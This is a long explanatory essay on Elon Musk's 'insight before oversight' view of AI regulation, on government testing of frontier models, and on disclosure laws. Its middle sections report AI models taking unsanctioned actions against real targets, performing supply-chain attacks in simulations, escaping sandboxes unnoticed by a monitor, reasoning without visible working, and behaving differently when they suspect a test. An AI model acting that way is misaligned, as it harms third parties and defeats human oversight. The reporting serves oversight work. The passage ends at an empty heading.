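# "Insight before oversight": Elon Musk's 2023 advice on regulating frontier AI

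## What Musk said, when and to whom

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and the founder of the AI company xAI, has argued since 2017 that governments should find out what AI companies are doing before they write rules for them. His best-known statements of this view date from 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of AI, at Bletchley Park. Musk attended the summit, spoke to reporters there, and on the second evening appeared on stage in London with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

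The summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier labs. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank sorts the discussion into four risks: misuse, mainly by people outside governments; unpredicted capabilities; systems that escape human control; and harm from AI's spread through society, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

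On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (Seal, 2023) reported that the declaration warns of possible "catastrophic" harm from AI. Its signatories agreed to study the risks they share and to develop policies across borders. The declaration imposed no rules on companies.

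Britain also founded a testing body that month, the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had promised it on 26 October in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) at the Royal Society. He wanted it to do pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the public can use it. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests frontier models.

Musk came to Bletchley as a competitor as well as a critic. He was a founding co-chair of OpenAI, contributed to its original $1 billion of funding, left in 2018 and announced xAI in July 2023, according to Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*. (xAI is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI.) In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the AI race. He incorporated xAI that same month, according to a Financial Times report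 cited by Duffy and Maruf in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’ even as he invests*.

Musk uses "insight" to mean a government's knowledge of what AI companies are building, without any power to direct them. "Oversight" means rules for those companies and the power to apply them. A "referee" is an independent body that watches the companies, though its power to act on what it sees varies considerably across his statements.

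### The sentence at Bletchley Park

Musk told reporters at Bletchley Park on Wednesday 1 November that "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight", as William James reported for Reuters. The quote is often misattributed to his conversation with Sunak, which took place the next day. Musk had just admitted that he did not know what the fair rules would be. He hoped the summit would set up a "framework for insight", so that a "third-party referee" could observe the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm" if it had concerns.

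City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity* carries a longer version, which Musk gave to the Press Association news agency. He said that proposals for rules would follow once the framework existed, and that the rule-makers would work them out "in concert with the AI companies", much as the teams in a sport might settle what they all consider fair. Asked whether he would press Sunak for a certain type of policy, he said he would call for the framework, and added, "I'm not pushing for a particular policy". The referee he described could watch and raise the alarm but, unlike a referee in sport, could not stop play.

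Another remark from that day also changed in the retelling. Villegas (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* that Musk expressed concern that governments would "jump the gun" on rules. In the fuller text from James, however, Musk attributed that worry to "people in the AI field" and then said he thought such a rush was "unlikely to happen".

### The talk at Lancaster House

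The conversation with Sunak took place on Thursday 2 November at Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London, after the summit had closed. Sunak said that companies and governments had agreed that day that governments should, ideally, test models before release, and asked what else they ought to do. Musk answered that most software puts nobody in danger, but that digital superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) poses a risk to the public, so government has a role. He said that people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with regulators expected regulation to crush innovation and be annoying, and he agreed that "it will be annoying". But he argued that "having a referee is a good thing" and that nobody proposes to play sport without one. This time he named government as the referee.

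Sunak then asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk doubted it, saying that AI's capability was growing five-fold or perhaps ten-fold a year, a speed that governments are not used to. He added that even without firm regulations or any means of enforcement, "simply having insight" and being able to tell the public about concerns "will be very powerful". Sunak replied, "hopefully we can do better than that".

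Those words come from Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, the most readable transcript of the talk. Its editors say they made only minor edits for clarity, but they cut a good deal. The transcript omits the audience's questions and an exchange about content moderation on X, Musk's social network, that appears in a three-minute video extract on Dailymotion. So the absence of a remark from Skeptic's transcript doesn't prove that Musk didn't say it on stage.

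Metacast's *Latest* (2026), a podcast page that presents the old talk as a new interview, provides a fuller record in the form of a machine transcript of a 41-minute recording. The transcript runs from Sunak's first compliment through the audience's questions to the closing thanks, and the length fits the 40 minutes that journalists reported at the time. The word "oversight" does not occur in it, and "insight" occurs once, in the passage about highlighting concerns. Machine transcripts contain errors (this one has "so we're having insight" where Skeptic has "simply having insight"), but no sentence in it resembles the famous one. The timing also suggests that the sentence came from elsewhere, because Villegas quoted it in an article dated 1 November that described the Sunak event as still to come.

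The recording also changes the tone of the exchange. In Skeptic's version, Sunak seems to be correcting Musk for settling for very little. In the longer version, Musk first adds that it would still be very good if insight is "all that's accomplished", and when Sunak hopes to do better, Musk replies "Hopefully" in the transcript. He was offering insight without enforcement as a minimum rather than the goal. Skeptic also cut a passage in which Sunak said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed that labs should not be "marking their own homework". Sunak gave that as the reason for having an independent institute.

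### Where the idea came from

Musk had given the same advice six years earlier, on 15 July 2017, when he spoke to the US National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. The full text is in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*. He called AI a fundamental risk to civilization and said it should be regulated early, because it would be too late by the time governments reacted to a disaster. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office getting rid of regulations, and was surprised to hear an entrepreneur ask for new ones before anyone knew what they would be regulating. Musk answered that a "standard regulatory agency" would first gain insight into the state of AI activity, then make rules once it understood the situation.

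Musk first used the formula to defend early regulation to a politician who disliked regulation. In 2023 he used nearly the same words while talking about AI developers who feared that rules would come too soon. The wording suits both purposes because it puts insight before oversight without setting a date for either.

Musk distinguished between insight and oversight on 2 August 2017, during Tesla's quarterly earnings call. His warnings about AI had by then brought criticism from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and others, and he wanted to make clear that he was not asking anyone to stop developing it. Korosec (2017) printed the remarks in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Musk said that government should understand what is going on "and then decide what rules are appropriate".

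In a 2018 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, quoted on NowComment, Musk recommended a government committee that would spend "a year or two gaining insight" and then write rules in consultation with industry. In later statements, he proposed the same steps without a deadline.

Musk made two more appearances before the summit. He recorded an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, on 13 April 2023, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Fox broadcast the part about regulation on 17 April. Musk described an agency that would seek insight, ask the industry's opinion and then propose rules, which he hoped would be "grudgingly accepted by the major players in AI", as PYMNTS reported. He also told Carlson there should be "some government oversight", according to RICentral's *Musk on AI regulation*,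 so he did not mean insight to replace oversight.

On 13 September 2023, Musk joined other technology executives at a closed forum on AI in the US Senate. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee,’ but Congress is ‘not yet’* (2023) reports the longest version of his procedure, which he gave to reporters afterwards. A group forms to understand the situation and then proposes rules. Industry objects, the parties reach "sort of a consensus", and the result becomes law or regulation. He thought Congress was "not yet" ready for this, but that the country would probably have a separate AI regulator at some point, like the agencies for aviation and communications.

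| Date | Venue and audience | Musk's words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2017 | National Governors Association, Providence | "the first order of business would be to gain insight" | The Singju Post |
| 2 August 2017 | Tesla earnings call | "insight is different from oversight" | Korosec |
| 17 April 2023 (broadcast) | Fox News, interview with Tucker Carlson | "start with a group that initially seeks insight into AI" | Duffy and Maruf |
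| 13 September 2023 | Reporters, after the Senate forum in Washington | "It starts with insight" | Fox Business |
| 1 November 2023 | Reporters, Bletchley Park | "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight" | James |
| 2 November 2023 | On stage with Rishi Sunak, Lancaster House | "simply having insight and being able to highlight concerns to the public" | Skeptic |

Musk's proposals for who should act as referee varied much more than the order of steps he proposed. In Providence he wanted regulators who could make every company pause, and let them go on only when "convinced that it's safe to proceed". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a later conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, in which he said that somebody has to tell a company what is okay and what is not, "or at least report back to the public".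 He preferred government for the job. He conceded that companies can bend a government agency to their interests, but he thought this less likely than with an industry group. At Bletchley Park he proposed a neutral third party that could only sound the alarm, and a day later he again proposed government. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* reported that by July 2026 he was proposing that competing labs review each other's models before release, with government as the last resort.

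### How the Sunak interview went down

The British press disliked the event, though much of the criticism had little to do with AI policy. The New Statesman reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that journalists sat in the back rows and could not ask questions. Its writer called the event a "fawning, softball interview". Sam Coates of Sky News, quoted in The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, described it as "one of the maddest events I've ever covered". Gray was milder in *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, finding the talk hard to enjoy and equally hard to hate. Musk had not helped. Hours beforehand, Henshall noted, he posted a cartoon mocking political leaders who professed to take AI risk seriously at the summit.

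The more serious complaint, made before the interview took place, was that a prime minister was giving a platform to the owner of companies with an interest in the rules. In PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, Tania Duarte, co-founder of the non-profit We and AI, said the government was handing "the seat of democracy" to a private firm. She was referring to Sunak's promotional video, in which the number on the door of 10 Downing Street turned into the X logo. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, thought a prime minister who was really interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people. A Savanta poll for the same article found that 55 per cent of the British public believed large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

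Sunak defended himself in a BBC interview by saying that Musk had invested in and developed AI and had warned about its risks for more than a decade, and that countries would have to work with the companies building it. Some politicians in both main parties made a similar case, and one Conservative MP said the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. These are reasonable grounds for hearing Musk, but they do not explain why the prime minister should interview him, on terms that kept reporters from asking any questions.

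The critics in PoliticsHome talked about X and Tesla, but Musk had a more direct stake through xAI, which released its first model, Grok, to testers the weekend after the talk, as GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) pointed out. A new lab might prefer that rules wait while it catches up. The advice is unlikely to have been a tactic for xAI, since Musk was already giving it six years before the company existed. That doesn't show that he was disinterested, though. In 2017 he was already a co-founder of OpenAI, and when he told the governors that AI companies would complain about regulation, he made an exception for his own: "most of them, not mine".

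### Quoting it correctly

Elon Musk told reporters at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023 that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". Either Reuters or the Press Association can be cited as the source. The shorter "insight before oversight" is a paraphrase, not a quotation. Musk used the words "annoying" and "simply having insight" the next day, when speaking to Sunak at Lancaster House. Quoting "simply having insight" without the "even if" that came before it makes a fallback look like a proposal to do without rules.

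## Step one: giving a government insight into AI companies

A government that followed Musk's advice would need four things to learn what AI companies are building: access to models before release, staff who can test them, information about how companies train models and use them internally, and freedom to publish its concerns. Britain has come closest to having all four. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier models, but it has no legal right to see them. In September 2026, Anthropic released a major model without submitting it to the institute first.

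### What insight requires

Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in organising the Bletchley summit, told MPs a week later why governments should test models themselves. He argued in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. He also expected competition to limit the companies' own checks. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no significant rival, but Clifford thought the commercial pressure to release the next version early would be very large.

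Clifford wanted governments to receive each model in the same form as the public. Testers can examine a chatbot by chatting with it. But if customers will be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), testers have to fine-tune it too, and if a company plans to publish the whole model, testers need all of it. Otherwise they will miss what a hostile user could do by modifying it. AISI has since run some models with their safeguards switched off to see how they behave without them.

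Access is of little use without people who can design the tests. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its staff can measure things that ministers would otherwise have to take on trust from the companies, such as the length of cyber task that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Doubling every 4.7 months is almost a six-fold increase in a year. That falls between the two growth rates Musk guessed at on stage, though he was talking about AI in general.

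Tests tied to a public launch can miss what companies do with models they keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Mythos Preview model generally available, because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. AISI still tested it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on one range and three of ten on the other, which no model had solved before.

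Even a thorough test of that kind reveals little about how a lab supervises the AI agents working inside it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. As a possible remedy, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would check how the lab monitors its internal agents and what those agents are permitted to do, and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The heads of some frontier labs have committed to hosting such assessments. Without these assessments, a government may not learn of a problem inside a lab until the lab chooses to report it.

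When AISI is free to publish, outsiders can judge its tests as well as the models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tests for sabotage. Testers have a model work as a research assistant in a simulated frontier lab and watch whether it undermines safety research. They tested four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, and outsiders need such details to judge how much the result is worth.

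### Access by agreement

Nine leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before release. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the governments were those of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia, and that the tests would look for the most extreme risks. AISI's agreements with companies also kept its testers' questions out of the training of later models. Chinese companies were not part of the deal because, Clifford said, they had no customers outside China. That reason no longer applied once Chinese labs published models that anyone could download.

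AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, a Commerce Department body that also tests models by agreement with companies. The initials stood for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by October 2026 AISI was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had access to both models before release but published the reports afterwards.

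Companies benefit from these arrangements, which helps explain why they cooperate. They use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the example of "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. AISI's testers took minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

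The arrangement's weakness became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to American vetting organisations before releasing it to selected users. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first.

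The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The gap was short, but it exposed a condition that the 2023 agreement had left out. Britain can test a model only if the company consents and, when the company is American, the US government at least tolerates it.

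The United States set up its own voluntary scheme through an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe how it works in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Under the order, the model would next go to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together.

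The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that stays out faces no penalty, although Levi and colleagues point out that it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. In practice, though, the administration soon began restricting access to models. Jones recounts that over the summer it banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the guardrails, and later restored access. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A lab deciding in the autumn of 2026 whether to volunteer a model therefore knew that the government could restrict its sales.

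### Disclosure by law

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, signed two days before the Bletchley summit, instead required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order's great advantage was that officials could learn of a model months before anyone could test it, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training. The 2026 benchmark is a better guide to danger because it measures what a model can do, but it can't be used until the model exists.

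California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. It does not give the state the right to test models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so the law's future depends partly on the federal government.

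The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, which the European Commission can demand. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to impose fines and to demand access to a model to evaluate it.

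Disclosure laws apply even to unwilling companies, but they mostly produce documents that companies write about themselves. Voluntary testing lets experts examine the model directly, but only for as long as the company agrees. A government could require companies to give experts that access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Even the Trump administration has moved some way towards compulsion. Its AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

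### One model's test: GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much voluntary access can reveal, and how late the public hears about it. The test followed several incidents over the summer in which AI agents attacked real targets outside the cybersecurity exercise they were supposed to be completing. One happened at AISI itself. Its testers had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during an exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

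AISI wanted to know before Astra's release whether it would behave in the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test. The testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole exercise, including any outside targets, so nothing Astra did could cause harm. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

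Jones dates both the test and Astra's release to the first week of September, with the release on Thursday the 3rd. If those dates are right, OpenAI had days at most to act on what the testers found. AISI published its findings and a technical report on 28 September, 25 days after the release. The finding did not stop the release, and AISI had no power to block it. The finding was not clearly a reason to block it either, since the test measured what Astra attempts without its filters and gives much weaker evidence of what it could do with them on.

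On 2 December, three months after Astra became available to the public, more of AISI's findings came out. The model could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology site. Companies often supervise AI agents by having another model read their written reasoning, and an agent that can do this much thinking without writing it down gives that model much less to read.

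### What the tests miss

The simplest problem is that the government has little time. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4, but four years later the American scheme offers the government at most 30 days. Testing can also stop for reasons unrelated to the companies. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its work only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Astra arrived during that pause, which probably explains why AISI tested it in a simulation.

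Testing a model before release is also only one part of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes testing from monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation both depend on seeing what a model is doing, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports is getting harder.

For that study, AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. AISI was also testing a version without its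 safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

The newest model in the same study reached 32 per cent. AISI identified it only by a code name, DERWENT, and did not say which company owned it. This is better than publishing nothing, because other researchers can see where the technology is heading. But customers can't use the result to decide whether to trust a particular product, and the company avoids embarrassment. Even less is public about the American benchmark, because the tests themselves are classified.

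The most awkward problem is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according to 凤凰网科技. There is some evidence that suspicion affects what Mythos 5.2 does, although a model can suspect a test and still behave normally. In Anthropic's own audit, 43 per cent of transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Until someone measures that, a good result could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

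### Is publicity enough?

The Mythos 5 incident is the best evidence for Musk's claim that insight and publicity would be "very powerful" even without enforcement. AISI published an account of it on 4 August, even though its own decision to allow internet access was part of what happened. Without anyone having to be fined, AISI then changed its procedures, and in October Anthropic published a long investigation of its model's behaviour alongside an independent report.

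The dispute over access is weaker evidence. The White House reversed its request less than three weeks after the press revealed it, but the timing alone does not show that publicity was the cause. And the alarm came from journalists. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that when Anthropic bypassed AISI, sources told the Financial Times of concern inside the institute and in Whitehall. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic, Jones reported.

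That mild statement points to a difficulty with Musk's claim. Publicity works as a threat only if the testers can risk using it, and a body that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one. AISI is not under the companies' control, and it has published many unflattering results about models it names. Still, much of its effect on companies seems to come from private work on their safeguards, which requires insight but no publicity.

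None of these cases shows publicity keeping a model off the market. When Washington wanted to restrict Mythos over the summer, it used an export ban. So far, publicity has been good at getting companies and testers to explain themselves and fix problems after something has gone wrong. That is useful, but "very powerful" overstates it. A legal right of access would make publicity more effective, because testers could then criticise a company without risking their access to its next model.

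## Step two: deciding when insight should lead to rules

Musk advised governments to gain insight before regulating, but he didn't say how they would know when they had enough. Britain has had a testing institute since November 2023 and, three years later, still has no law on frontier AI. Ministers used to say they didn't understand the technology well enough to write one. Their main worry now is that Britain might lose access to the models if it passes a law.

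### The case for learning first

Musk never laid out his argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that does not understand a technology will write rules that miss the danger or burden harmless work.
2. Bad rules are hard to undo.
3. There is time to learn before the danger becomes serious.
4. So a government should learn first and write rules afterwards.

Regulators do write badly aimed rules when they don't understand what they are regulating. The 2023 testing agreement covered models that companies were about to release. A law that copied it would not have covered the models that labs use internally, although AISI now warns that risks emerge during development.

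A bad rule is easier or harder to undo depending on its legal form. Trump was able to cancel Biden's reporting requirements on his first day back in office because Biden had imposed them by executive order. An Act of Parliament takes longer to repeal, and companies that have already paid to comply with it may want to keep it as a barrier to newcomers.

The claim that there is time to learn is the weakest premise, and Musk's own warnings that governments react slowly count against it.

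Musk's advice matched what Britain was already doing. On 26 October 2023, six days before Musk spoke to reporters at Bletchley Park, Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand", and said the government would instead build its ability to evaluate models.

Sunak's preference for innovation also gave him a reason to wait. He called it a "point of principle" that his government would presume in favour of innovation, and after the speech he told reporters that this approach had historically served Britain well, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Better knowledge of AI would remove the worry about writing bad laws, but it would not by itself change a minister's preference not to regulate.

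The same day, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim of ignorance "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), saying that it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His criticism is fair about biased decisions, which researchers had studied for years. It is less convincing about the extreme risks that most concerned Sunak, because he was talking about abilities that future models might have.

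### Objections and replies

Nobody has to declare that the government has learned enough to make rules. New models keep arriving with new abilities to study, so a minister who wants to wait can always truthfully say that there is more to learn. In February 2024 Sunak's government said that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured, but it did not say how anyone would recognise when that had happened.

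Musk's later versions of the advice set no time limit, so they give a government determined to stall a respectable excuse. Such a government would find some other excuse without them, and a defender of Musk could therefore reply that the order of steps does not cause the stalling. The defender could also point out that Musk used this order in 2017 to argue for acting early, and that in 2018 he allowed only "a year or two" for the first step.

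Companies can also withhold whatever the law does not require them to disclose. On a strict reading of "insight before oversight", the government would need insight before it could impose a legal duty to disclose, even if it could not get that insight without the duty. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI was a small example of the problem. If companies will not cooperate, at least some rules have to come before insight.

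British ministers answer that forcing AI companies to cooperate could leave the government knowing less. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release.

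The danger is real, but the available figures suggest it is smaller than he implied. GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Smith (2026) cites these figures in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as evidence that regulation is already slowing British access. But Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its 7 per cent, and the figure for the EU, which has the AI Act, was only four points higher. Companies might give up Britain more readily because it is a smaller market. Still, they seem to have occasionally delayed releases in the EU rather than boycotted it.

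A technology can also become entrenched while officials study it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can easily change a technology's course but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

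Musk's defenders can cite half of this dilemma in support of his advice. The commission's mistake was a failure of insight, and strict rules about dust would have done little about traffic deaths or exhaust fumes. Collingridge himself recommended that governments choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct later, rather than simply regulate early.

Whether that answer works for AI depends on how a company releases its model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, and in the summer of 2026 Washington banned exports of Mythos and then restored access. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, so regulators who wait to learn about its risks before making rules can learn too late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.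 When Sunak asked Musk about open-source models, Musk called them "somewhat inevitable" and said that he did not quite know what to do about them, according to Skeptic.

### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers have had much the same argument under the name of "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors made the case for it in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They want policy that is guided by scientific understanding and speeds up the production of evidence. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

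Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are warier of the phrase. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) they argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. Companies also influence what evidence exists, because they do much of the research and choose what to publish. The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry's in the 1980s, when companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

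The comparison with tobacco is a useful warning, but it does not show whether a given request for evidence is sincere. Tobacco companies disputed the harm from smoking after it had already killed large numbers of smokers. Many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened, so the uncertainty about them is more genuine.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell say the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals to serve that aim. Both groups would therefore accept some binding rules before governments fully understand AI, provided the rules produce knowledge. They disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

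That distinction improves on Musk's, which put all rules after insight. Banning the release of a model requires much more knowledge than requiring companies to report incidents, because an unnecessary ban could keep a useful medical or security tool from everyone, while an unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time.

### What delay costs, on Musk's own figures

According to Skeptic's transcript, Musk told Sunak that AI was growing in capability by "at least five-fold, perhaps ten-fold per year". Suppose a government studies AI for one year and then takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force. At five-fold annual growth, models would be 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as capable when the law took effect as when the study began, or 1,000 times as capable at ten-fold growth. If the study took two years, the upper limit Musk suggested in 2018, those figures would rise to 625 and 10,000.

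Counting from the end of the study is fairer, since officials keep learning until then. Even so, if lawmaking took two years, the rule would apply to models 25 to 100 times as capable as the last ones officials examined. To keep that gap below tenfold, a government would have to finish the law within 12 to 17 months.

Musk defined no measure of capability, so these numbers only illustrate the effect of delay. (Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "perhaps five or tenfold", which makes the lower figure less certain.) On stage, he made a similar calculation about open-source models, but not about governments. He said that open-source models trailed closed ones by six to 12 months, and that with five-fold growth a model one year behind would be five times worse.

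AISI at least defines its measure of hacking ability, as the length of cyber task that a model can complete. That length would grow about 200-fold in three years at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, but only about 23-fold at the rate it had estimated the previous November. A minister planning a law three years ahead would have had to raise the forecast almost nine-fold within three months.

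Fast growth is also a reason to be careful about early rules, because a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. The case for waiting depends on the rule's content. A list of forbidden abilities based on today's models will become outdated, but a duty to report serious incidents will be about as useful for next year's models as for this year's, so there is much less to gain by waiting to impose it.

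### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

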